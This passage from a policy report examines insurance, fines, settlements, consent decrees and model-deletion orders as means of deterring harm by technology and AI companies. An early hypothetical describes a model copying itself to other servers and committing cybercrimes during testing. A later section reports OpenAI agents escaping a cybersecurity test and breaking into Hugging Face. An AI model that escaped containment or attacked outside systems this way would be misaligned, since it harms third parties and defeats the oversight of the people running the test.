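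Trout expects the most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where pressure from customers is weakest. His AI example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. He also thinks that young venture-funded companies tend to be overconfident about disasters, and that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the reputation of every developer, including careful ones. A single insurer covering all of them would have a reason to pay for safety research that no individual developer wants to fund. Car insurers similarly fund a joint institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

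Insurers have also failed in this role. Some have set premiums too low in order to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to comply only superficially or to hide information that could be used against them. The developer-owned mutual that Trout proposes would have no competitors to undercut. He would also ban pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer could otherwise satisfy the law by paying premiums to itself. He thinks the arrangement would work best if victims didn't have to prove fault, since there would be less to litigate.

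Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without legislation, and ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Requiring only broad, general cover wouldn't solve this, because developers would mostly be insured against routine claims, such as copyright disputes, where he sees less to gain.

The best evidence that insurance prevents harm, however, comes from leaking fuel tanks in Texas and Michigan, where insurers competed for thousands of customers. Trout himself classifies these leaks as small, frequent accidents. His case for having one insurer cover a few companies against enormous losses relies more on theory, and on industries such as nuclear power where nobody can isolate the insurer's effect. A mutual insurer would also belong to the companies it was supposed to discipline. If four or five developers own it, they may agree on standards that suit all of them, or that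 mainly hinder a sixth. They would also have to let the insurer examine models that they keep secret from each other.

### Whether anyone can price the risk

Many people doubt that insurers can price catastrophic AI risk. A 2025 article by Schwarcz and Wolff, which Trout cites, draws on experience with cybersecurity to discuss the limits of using liability and insurance to make AI safe. To address this doubt, Trout examines how insurers have priced catastrophic cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism risks.

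The United States had about 6,300 new fuel tank leaks a year, and an insurer could see a tank's age, material and leak history. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, have no record of catastrophes, and each new model may be dangerous in ways the last one wasn't.

In the invented case, the insurer's estimate of the risk determines whether the firm buys the $200 million precaution. An insurer that puts the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1% would charge $50 million for full cover, allowing for the firm's 50% chance of liability. It would take off $25 million if the firm bought the precaution, so the firm wouldn't buy it. An insurer that puts the chance at 5% would charge $2.5 billion and take off $1.25 billion. The discount covers the cost of the precaution only if the insurer puts the chance at 0.8% or more. The true figure is 1%, so even a slight underestimate could leave the firm with no financial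 reason to buy the precaution.

An insurer that cannot estimate the chance of a disaster can still refuse to cover firms that lack a particular precaution, as one tank insurer did with old steel tanks. It then has to judge only whether the precaution is worth having, which is easier. But if the law requires AI developers to carry insurance, a refusal keeps the model off the market, so the insurer in effect decides which models are licensed. It would know no more about unprecedented dangers than a government official does, but it would have the advantage of losing its own money if it judged wrongly.

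The insurer's own funds limit that advantage. An insurer with $10 billion facing a $100 billion claim is itself judgment-proof, so it has the same reason as the developer to neglect the worst outcomes. Saving enough to cover the claim would also take too long. If five developers each paid the fair premium of $500 million a year, the insurer would need 40 years to collect $100 billion, and the disaster might happen in the third year.

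Governments can cover losses that private insurers won't. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a federal program to share the losses. But a government that promised to pay for AI disasters and charged every developer the same amount, or nothing, would repeat the mistake of the tank funds on a much larger scale. To preserve any deterrence, it would have to charge careless developers more, and so would again face the problem of estimating the risk.

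Even if insurers estimated the risk poorly, insurance might be useful if it revealed near misses. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would learn about incidents that the companies don't tell each other, and it could make prompt reporting a condition of cover. As the tank insurers' rules suggest, it could avoid encouraging secrecy by raising premiums only modestly for an incident that a firm reports and cancelling the cover of a firm that hides one.

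Any requirement to buy insurance needs a penalty for not complying. Texas could refuse to renew the licence of a producer without a bond, so officials only had to check one document a year. A fine capped at $1 million would not make an AI developer pay a $500 million premium.

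## Fines and repayments in data and AI cases

Technology companies have faced far larger sanctions than oil producers or gas stations, mostly for misusing personal data. Some of them now train AI models, and lawsuits over AI training have begun to produce payments on the same scale. None of these cases is an experiment, so the best anyone can do is compare each payment with the company's size or gain and look at what the company did afterwards.

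### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had deceived users about who could see their information. The FTC (2019) said this was almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy or data-security penalty worldwide. The agency could seek a penalty because Facebook was already under a 2012 order against the same kind of deception.

The payment was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, or a little over a month of sales, and MPR News (2019) predicted that it would have little effect on the company. For deterrence, the gain from the violation matters more. The FTC alleged that Facebook let outside apps collect data about users' friends until at least June 2018, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. The penalty was roughly 3% of Facebook's revenue from 2013 to 2018, which totaled about $160 billion. If the sharing added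 more than that to revenue, after costs, it would have been profitable even if Facebook had known from the start that it would be caught. The gain is hard to estimate because open access for app developers mostly helped Facebook grow and brought in little money directly.

Facebook's share price rose by nearly 2% on the day newspapers first reported the size of its FTC penalty. The company had warned investors in April to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion, and some may also have feared restrictions on its business. Even so, directors of other companies would have seen a share price rise on news of a record penalty. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) quotes a later article by Rohit Chopra, one of the two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement: "Corporate recidivism has become normalized and calculated as the cost of doing business."

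### European fines that companies have not yet paid

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, so the maximum grows with revenue and has little to do with the victims' losses. Italy used the law to fine OpenAI €15 million in 2024. Most of the very large fines come from Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. The Irish regulator imposed more than half of the €1.2 billion in fines issued across Europe in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection watchdogs impose €1.2bn in fines in 2024* (2025).

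Ireland's Data Protection Commission has collected almost none of the money it has imposed in fines. Foxe's *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported that the regulator had imposed €4.04 billion over six years and received €20 million, about half of one percent. It had received only €815,000 of the €1.55 billion it imposed in 2023. Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid €17 million of the €20 million in a single payment. The Fiscal Council's *Potential windfalls from data protection fines* (2024) lists that as the only large fine that a court had confirmed and the state had collected. By September 2026, the regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in total and still received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

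Irish law forbids the regulator from collecting a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal delays that confirmation. A company therefore has reason to appeal even if it expects to lose. But delaying a fine saves much less than escaping it. If Meta pays its €1.2 billion fine from 2023 five years late and earns 8% a year on the money until then, the delay cuts the effective cost to about €820 million, assuming the regulator charges no interest.

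Meta seems to expect to have to pay its fines. Its Irish subsidiary has set aside €4 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Meta's Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026), and companies normally make such a provision when they think payment is probable. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld a €530 million fine on TikTok. The half-percent collection rate therefore makes these fines look weaker than they are, though a manager who expects to change jobs before the company pays may still ignore them.

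Changes in conduct are harder to find. Meta's €1.2 billion fine came with an order to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but within weeks a new agreement between the EU and the United States made the transfers lawful again. An Irish court upheld TikTok's fine but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending transfers to China (Stanciuc, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, 2026). Google is contesting a €403 million fine over location data (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). The fine is roughly 0.1% of its parent company's annual revenue.

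### Clearview AI, which ignored its fines

Clearview AI is a small New York company that copies photos of faces from the internet and sells police the ability to search them. French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators have fined it roughly €100 million in total, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. Clearview's shares were worth about $225 million in January 2024, so the fines come to about half the company's value, whereas Facebook's penalty was about 1% of its market value.

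The heavy Dutch fine did little to deter Clearview, which has no office or other assets in the EU for a regulator to seize. The company neither appealed nor paid. Its chief legal officer called the fine "unenforceable," according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). France had ordered Clearview in 2022 to delete the data of people in France, as Euronews (2024) reported. In 2024 the Dutch regulator found that Clearview's violations had continued after the regulator's investigation. Clearview claimed more than 10 billion faceprints in 2022 and more than 60 billion photos by 2025. The two numbers may not count the same thing, but the company clearly kept collecting.

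Fines and the threat of fines may have deterred Clearview's customers in the EU. Sweden fined its police for using the service, the Dutch regulator threatened Dutch organizations with heavy fines if they did so, and Clearview now says it has no customers in the EU. The Dutch authority is also considering personal penalties for Clearview's directors, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*, and noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose executives to prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. Shavell suggests this approach for injurers whose assets a fine can't reach.

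Clearview has behaved differently in places where a court might be able to enforce a judgment. It contested a British fine of more than £7.5 million, imposed in 2022, up to a Court of Appeal hearing in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The money is probably not its main worry, since the company argues that a British order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). In Illinois, it settled with the ACLU, a civil liberties group, and accepted a permanent nationwide ban on selling its database to most private businesses.

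A separate American class action against Clearview ran into the judgment-proof problem. The lawyers for the class said the company "did not have anywhere near the cash to pay fair compensation," according to Biometric Update. They accepted a 23% stake in the company, which the trial judge valued at $51.75 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025). Taking shares gets around the shortage of cash and puts the cost on the owners, who can change what the company does. But it also means the victims make more money if Clearview collects and sells more faces. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, said the deal effectively made class members endorse the activity they were suing over.

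A federal appeals court threw out the Clearview settlement in July 2026. The court found nothing inherently wrong with paying in equity or leaving out an injunction (Hamilton, 2026). It rejected the settlement because the nationwide class and the state groups, whose members stood to receive far more, had no separate representatives in the negotiations (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026). Years after the lawsuits began, Clearview still had not paid the class.

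### Sums fixed by statute in Illinois and Texas

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to obtain consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was careless, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, without proving a financial loss. The money goes to victims, like restitution, but the legislature sets the amount, as with a civil penalty.

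Facebook users in Illinois sued the company in 2015 over a feature that recognized faces in photos and suggested whom to tag. In February 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement, which was less than 1% of Facebook's 2020 revenue. That November the company announced that it would shut down the feature worldwide and delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

Facebook's withdrawal of face tagging is one of the clearest cases of a company giving up a product after a payment, but the payment was only one of several pressures. The FTC's 2019 order also restricted Facebook's use of face recognition, and the company cited public concern and unclear rules. The tagging feature can't have been worth much compared with Facebook's advertising, while every new face added to the company's potential liability. A developer whose main product is an AI model would have far more to lose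 by withdrawing it. Meta began using face recognition again in 2024, to catch advertisements that misused celebrities' faces.

Texas has a similar law that only the state attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Texas sued Meta in February 2022, three months after Meta announced it would close the feature. They settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years, which was about 1% of Meta's 2023 revenue. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the shutdown, but the prospect of one may have contributed, since the law had been in force for over a decade.

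Fixed sums can also grow out of proportion to the harm. In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. At $1,000 a scan, an employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year could then claim $500,000 a year, and White Castle estimated its exposure at more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to "at most, one recovery." In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already under way, according to Reed Smith, a law firm. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that lawyers expect the appeals court's ruling to reduce settlements.

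The amended law still suits harm spread across many people, because total damages rise with the number of people affected. Apple faces a claim of up to $32.5 billion over face grouping in its Photos app, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). In September 2026 a judge refused to end the case but dissolved one of its three classes (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*), so the maximum may now be lower.

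### Anthropic and the pirated books

The largest payment so far over the training of an AI model came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the developer of the Claude models. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from millions of pirated copies was not. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, a little over $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books. The settlement equaled 0.8% of the company's recent $183 billion valuation, but almost a third of its annual revenue at the time.

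An ordinary copy of a book might have cost $20, so Anthropic paid over a hundred times what it saved on each one. This severe penalty should discourage other developers from pirating books. But the settlement required Anthropic to destroy only the pirated files, not its models, and the payment was small compared with the value of having competitive models early.

Anthropic changed how it acquired books before it was sued in August 2024. According to the judge's ruling, legal concerns had made the company less keen on pirated books, and in early 2024 it hired a former Google executive to find other sources. It then bought and scanned millions of printed books. This is unusually direct evidence that expected liability changed a developer's conduct. The court would not have uncovered it without a lawsuit over the earlier piracy. Deterrence was only partial, because Anthropic kept the pirated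 library.

### What set the totals

Dividing each payment by the number of people or works involved gives a rough idea of what determined its size.

| Case | Total | Number of people or works | Average | What the law allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Facebook, 2019 | $5 billion | 185 million daily users in the US and Canada | $27 | Up to about $42,500 per violation |
| Illinois users and Facebook, 2021 | $650 million | 6.9 million class members | $94 | $1,000 or $5,000 per violation |
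| Texas and Meta, 2024 | $1.4 billion | About 30 million Texans | $47 | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Authors and Anthropic, 2025 | $1.5 billion | About 482,000 books | $3,100 | $750 to $150,000 per work |

Both sides negotiated these totals knowing that the statutory maximum was enormous, and did not base any of them on the victims' measured losses. If a court had counted one violation per daily user, Facebook's maximum penalty in 2019 would have been almost $8 trillion, which no judge would have imposed.

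The averages were higher in the two cases where the law set a minimum as well as a maximum. If the companies lost, the minimum was $360 million for Anthropic and about $7 billion for Facebook in Illinois, regardless of how a judge assessed the harm. Four cases can't establish a pattern, especially since Facebook's Illinois settlement was less than a tenth of that minimum. But a guaranteed minimum would plausibly strengthen the plaintiffs' position more than a maximum that no one expects a court to impose.

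When there are enough victims, even a large sum may be too small to distribute. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* describes a $62 million settlement over location data that gives money to lawyers and outside organizations but none to users, because the court agreed that paying everyone would be "infeasible." Split among 100 million people, the money would be 62 cents each. Google pays the same amount whoever receives it, so the settlement should deter about as well as one that paid the victims, though it is poor restitution.

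### What US agencies can make a first offender pay

Because of *AMG Capital v. FTC* and the limits on first-time penalties, a developer that harms millions of people in a new way might pay the FTC nothing. The photo app Everalbum, which allegedly deceived its users about face recognition, paid no fine in its 2021 settlement but had to delete its models. Firms that collect data from children without parental consent can owe a penalty for a first violation, because a specific rule forbids it. The education company Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty for this in 2023, but the FTC suspended it because Edmodo couldn't pay.

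*AMG* limits the money the FTC can win in court, but firms can still agree to pay. The antivirus software maker Avast settled for $16.5 million in 2024 over charges that it sold users' browsing data after promising to block tracking. A company is likely to settle for less if it knows the FTC would struggle to win money from a judge.

The Supreme Court restricted penalties further in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The SEC had fined a hedge fund manager for fraud in a proceeding before an in-house judge. The Court held 6–3 that he had a right to a jury trial in federal court. The ruling changed little for the FTC, which already has to go to court for penalties, but it threatened other agencies' power to impose fines themselves.

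Phone companies soon used SEC v. Jarkesy, a 2024 Supreme Court decision requiring jury trials for some agency fines, to contest fines for selling customers' location data. In 2025 one appeals court cancelled a $57 million fine on AT&T, partly because it thought the case resembled an ordinary negligence suit. Two other appeals courts upheld similar fines on Verizon and T-Mobile, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider the issue. The AT&T court's reasoning would also affect AI cases, because a penalty for skipping a reasonable safety test resembles a negligence claim. Under that reasoning, an AI regulator could still seek penalties before a jury, but it would probably bring fewer cases, and each would take longer. Congress could partly make up for this by setting larger penalties.

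### What usually follows an AI incident

Multibillion-dollar settlements are exceptions. Of the 1,060 AI incidents that Xiao and colleagues coded, 15% led to compensation or punishment of any kind, while 51% led to a public statement by those responsible. The compensation also varied widely. A court in Milan made Google pay an entrepreneur €3,800 over its autocomplete suggestions, and a background-check company provided $10.5 million in relief for inaccurate reports.

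About 11% of the incidents led to a change in the AI system's design, and about 11% led to content removal or a product recall. Some incidents may have led to both. Product changes were about as common as punishments. Companies made 109 of the 112 design changes, and regulators were involved in fewer than ten. But Xiao and colleagues did not report whether companies that paid were more likely to change their products than companies that didn't, so the redesigns could have been responses to legal risk, angry customers or embarrassment.

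Selection bias is a more basic problem with all of these cases. Researchers see only firms that broke the law, got caught and had enough money or notoriety to be worth pursuing. Suppose that 100 companies consider collecting facial data without consent and a law deters 90 of them. The public record then consists of the ten that went ahead, and the law looks useless. The record can also make a law look more effective than it is if regulators mostly pursue large companies with reputations to protect, because it will contain many firms that apologized and reformed, and few that quietly carried on.

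One way around the selection problem is to look for products that companies withheld. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognizes its owners' faces, in Illinois. When Google released a feature in 2018 that matched people's selfies to faces in famous paintings, it left out users in Illinois and Texas, the two states with the strongest biometric laws. Both companies acted without first being sanctioned and offered the same products in other states, so the threat of liability is the most likely explanation. But they lost little by withholding these products. Apple, by contrast, kept face grouping in Photos, a standard iPhone feature, and is defending it in court.

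## Consent decrees and whether companies keep to them

Unlike a fine, which ends once the company pays it, a consent decree stays in force for years. The FTC's orders normally last 20 years, which is longer than most of the executives who sign them will stay in their jobs.

### How a decree works over its life

An FTC case usually starts with an investigation and a draft complaint, which the two sides then negotiate over. The first settlement often involves no money. The company avoids a trial, and because it admits nothing, people who sue it later can't use the order alone as proof that it broke the law.

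The order usually forbids the company to repeat the deception and makes it run a privacy or security program. Every two years, an outside assessor hired by the company reports on whether the program works. If the company breaks the order, the FTC normally pursues the civil penalty through the Justice Department.

A court can enforce a ban on misleading users fairly easily by comparing what the company said with what it did, but a duty to run a good program is much harder to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to make its data security reasonable, because the order did not say what the laboratory had to do. An order telling an AI developer to test its models "reasonably" might fail for the same reason. An order that named the tests would survive in court but go out of date as the models changed.

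In the invented case, the firm saves $200 million for every year it skips the precaution. If an agency has a 30% chance of catching it each year, the firm will skip the precaution for 3.3 years on average and save about $670 million. It then signs a decree that costs it $100 million. The firm still comes out about $570 million ahead on the first violation, and the decree can only reduce the profit from the next one.

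### Google, Twitter and Facebook

Three large technology companies signed FTC orders within about two years of each other, and the agency later accused all three of breaking them.

| Company | First order became final | Later conduct, according to the FTC | Penalty | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011, over its social network Buzz | Told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them, then did | $22.5 million, 2012 | A Stanford researcher |
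| Twitter | March 2011, after hackers took over accounts | Used phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertising, 2013–2019 | $150 million, 2022 | Twitter's own disclosure |
| Facebook | August 2012, over users' privacy settings | Misled users again about who could see their data | $5 billion, 2019 | Press reports about Cambridge Analytica |

Google's penalty came less than a year after its order became final and equaled about five hours of its 2011 revenue. The FTC announced it on August 9, 2012, and made Facebook's order final the next day, so Facebook's directors had a recent, very low estimate of what a breach would cost. Facebook's eventual penalty was $5 billion, more than 200 times Google's. If the directors had expected that, they might have been more careful. Twitter paid about a dollar for each of the 140 million people whose contact details it had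 used.

These companies are not a fair sample, because a company that obeys its order rarely makes the news. Microsoft signed a similar order in 2002, and the FTC never publicly accused it of a breach over the next 20 years.

Twitter also provides some evidence that an order can restrain a company through its own employees. After Elon Musk bought it in 2022, he told staff to give outside writers full access to its systems. According to a 2024 letter from the FTC's chair to a congressional committee, longtime security employees, mindful of the order, made the writers work through Twitter staff instead. The FTC was defending its investigation of Twitter at the time, so it had a motive to show that the order worked. The account is still plausible, because an order gives employees who already want to be careful a legal reason to refuse an instruction.

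### What the assessors checked

Assessors exposed none of the three breaches. The accounting firm PwC reviewed Facebook's privacy program for the two years to February 2017 and found that its controls were working well enough. During those two years, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

Megan Gray, a lawyer formerly at the FTC, explained part of the reason in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). The reviews were attestations, in which an assessor can largely vouch for the company managers' assertions, but many readers took them for audits. The company also chose and paid the assessor, the same arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

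Facebook's 2019 order was meant to fix this. The assessor must gather and test its own evidence, the FTC must approve the choice of assessor, and the chief executive must certify compliance every quarter, with personal penalties for a false certificate.

The new assessor found problems. In May 2023 the FTC cited "gaps and weaknesses" in the company's privacy program and proposed to bar it from profiting from minors' data and to pause new products until the assessor approved the program. Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, went to court to block the proceeding. A judge refused to stop it in November 2023, and Meta sued again on constitutional grounds. More than a year after proposing the changes, the FTC still hadn't made them final. Better information about a company's conduct does not deter much if a penalty takes years to follow.

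### Boeing's agreement and PG&E's probation

Consumer privacy violations mostly cause diffuse harm, but two criminal cases show how supervision has worked where the danger was a disaster. Both imposed duties for several years with a heavier sanction in reserve, as consent decrees do, though neither case involved one.

In January 2021 Boeing settled a charge that it had deceived the US aviation regulator about software on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if it improved its compliance program. The prosecutors appointed no independent monitor, and Boeing reported on its own progress.

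On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement ended, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers had left out the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks in a later government audit of the production line, according to The New York Times. An outside monitor might not have spotted the missing bolts, because they were a manufacturing fault and the agreement dealt with fraud.

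Prosecutors declared in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor, but a judge rejected the deal, partly over how the monitor would be chosen. In 2025 a new administration replaced the plea with another agreement not to prosecute. Boeing committed $1.1 billion, including $455 million for its own safety and compliance work, and agreed to hire a consultant instead of having a monitor. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 but criticized the agreement as too weak to protect passengers. Boeing is a major defense contractor, and a conviction could have put its government work at risk. That made the threat of prosecution frightening, but it also made prosecutors reluctant to carry it out.

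The Californian utility PG&E had a monitor. A jury convicted the company of pipeline safety crimes after a gas explosion killed eight people in 2010. In January 2017 a judge sentenced it to five years' probation and a $3 million fine, both the legal maximum. A state regulator had already imposed a $1.6 billion penalty.

Within two years of PG&E beginning a five-year probation, its power lines started the Camp Fire, the deadliest wildfire in California's history. The company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Judge William Alsup, who supervised the probation from 2017, counted at least 31 wildfires and 113 deaths during the five years, and wrote that PG&E would emerge from probation as a "continuing menace to California."

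PG&E's monitor began with gas pipelines, where the crime had occurred, and turned to power lines only after the first big fires. In 2019 the monitor's inspectors reported that the company's contractors were missing many dangerous trees. The monitor could only report, and Judge Alsup had to decide what to order. In January 2019 he had proposed that PG&E inspect its entire grid and clear the hazards before summer. After the company put the cost at $75 billion to $150 billion, he instead required it only to follow state law and its own wildfire plan, and barred dividends until it did.

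Drought was also making fires more likely, and PG&E might have been more careless without probation, so the toll from the fires doesn't prove that probation had no effect. However, the company was heading for bankruptcy over fire damages and a corporation can't go to prison, so the court had little left to threaten it with. The drugstore chain Rite Aid was also bankrupt when the FTC accused it in 2023 of breaking an earlier order.

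A safety monitor at an AI developer could have the same trouble. If it found that a precaution was missing, a court would have to weigh that finding against the company's estimate of the cost before stopping the model, probably with less technical knowledge than the company. The decree could avoid this by specifying in advance which findings halt a release.

### Counting repeat offenders

Anecdotes about famous companies don't show how often settlements fail, and the available statistics are crude. Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said in an October 2021 speech that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements and convictions involved a company with an earlier settlement or conviction.

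The share of cases that involve repeat offenders differs from the share of companies that reoffend. Suppose the Justice Department concludes 1,000 cases over ten years, and 150 of them involve companies it had already dealt with during that time. The other 850 are first cases, so at most 150 of 850 companies, or 18%, returned. The remaining 82% or more may have obeyed the law, or may have reoffended without getting caught.

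Even a correct rate would be weak evidence about deterrence without a comparison. A bank with 200,000 employees in 60 countries has many more chances to break the law than a small manufacturer, and prosecutors watch it more closely after the first case. The closest thing to a comparison of similar companies is Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills, which detected no effect from consent orders. But mills already reported their pollution every month, so an order may have added little to what the regulator knew.

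### Orders that a new government can cancel

A twenty-year consent order also outlasts most governments, so later officials may set it aside. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving customers the means to write fake reviews. Some subscribers had generated thousands. Rytr paid nothing and agreed to stop selling the feature. The commissioners had approved the order three to two, and in January 2025 one of the two dissenters became the agency's chair. That July the White House told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. In December 2025, a year after the Rytr order became final, the agency set it aside, saying the original complaint had not described a violation.

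Cancelling the order, whether or not it was justified, reduces the penalty other firms should expect for breaking theirs. Suppose the hypothetical firm has signed a decree with a $400 million penalty for a breach, and audits have a 60% chance of detecting one. Its expected penalty is $240 million, so it buys the $200 million precaution. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that new officials will cancel the decree or ignore the breach, the expected penalty falls to $192 million and it skips the precaution.

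A court-entered consent decree is harder to undo than an agency order because a judge has to agree to end it. But someone still has to report violations to the judge, and that is usually the agency that obtained the decree, even if its leaders have changed.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

The closest thing to a consent decree over a frontier AI developer's safety decisions came from charity law. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to reorganize its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could object to the change. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they warned the board that safe deployment would be "required and enforced," according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California,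 Delaware AGs* (2025).

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding the next month (California Department of Justice, 2025). Under the memorandum, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same commitments.

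The memorandum lacks much of what gives an FTC order its force. It is a contract with no court or agency order behind it, and it sets no penalties. It doesn't require an outside audit of OpenAI's safety work or specifically require OpenAI to report a dangerous incident. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and the nonprofit must give notice before it changes the safety committee's authority or consents to a change of control. Disputes go to a San Francisco court. Both sides must consent to end the agreement, but a future attorney general could agree to release OpenAI.

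Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model and had met no resistance. His testimony appears in a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that considers the restructuring a loss for the public. His testimony is better evidence than a written commitment, but he didn't explain why the committee wanted the delays, and OpenAI might have agreed to them without the memorandum.

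In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required." The company realized that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The committee's clearest power, to halt a release, did not help because the models were still in testing. The committee also oversees development, but Not For Private Gain points out that it is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

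The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit can demand staff and other resources from the company, and the nonprofit's view prevails if they disagree. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people making a demand would also be receiving it. The agreement required a second director who served only the nonprofit. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* called this the "bare minimum."

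Making promises enforceable can also lead companies to promise less. California penalizes frontier developers that break their own published safety frameworks. According to Not For Private Gain, in May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to comply with this law that was weaker than the one it already had. The existing framework provides for outside parties to evaluate models, while under the enforceable one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input." A company negotiating a consent decree has the same reason to prefer vague commitments.

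California's strongest sanction under the memorandum would be to withdraw its consent to the restructuring, since that consent depended on OpenAI having supplied complete and accurate information. In May 2026, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 60 civic groups urged the attorney general to revisit the deal, and some members suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts. Reversing the restructuring would be disruptive, especially once the public owns shares, so the threat to withdraw consent may be no more credible than the threat to prosecute Boeing.

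California relied on other laws when it sued over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026. California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes and seeks the penalties that the memorandum doesn't provide. The state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages, so it evidently had not learned what it wanted to know from the promised meetings. OpenAI replied that its response to the attack had been "extensive and transparent," according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The defendants include the nonprofit whose committee was supposed to supervise the company's safety decisions.

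## Orders to delete AI models

A consent decree usually governs what a company does next and lets it keep what it has already built. In 2019 Google paid the FTC a civil penalty for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, but it kept the prediction software trained on the data. Wilf-Townsend recounts that Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that the fine did not remove the value the data had added to that software. Later that year the FTC, for the first time, ordered a company to delete its algorithms.

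### From Cambridge Analytica to Avast

That company was Cambridge Analytica, which wanted Facebook users' profile data to predict voters' personalities. According to the FTC, its app promised users that it would not download their names or other identifying information. It then collected Facebook IDs from at least 250,000 of them, along with names and other details from 50 million to 65 million of their friends.

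In November 2019 the FTC's *Final Order* gave Cambridge Analytica ten days to destroy the data and any work product, including algorithms, that came "in whole or in part" from it. The company also had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. But it had declared bankruptcy eighteen months earlier and never answered the complaint, so this first deletion order applied to a company that no longer needed its algorithms.

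*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) counts at least nine later settlements in which the FTC used the remedy. The table shows the main ones, with an Amazon case for contrast.

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Face-recognition models built with users' photos |
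| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission | Models built with the children's data |
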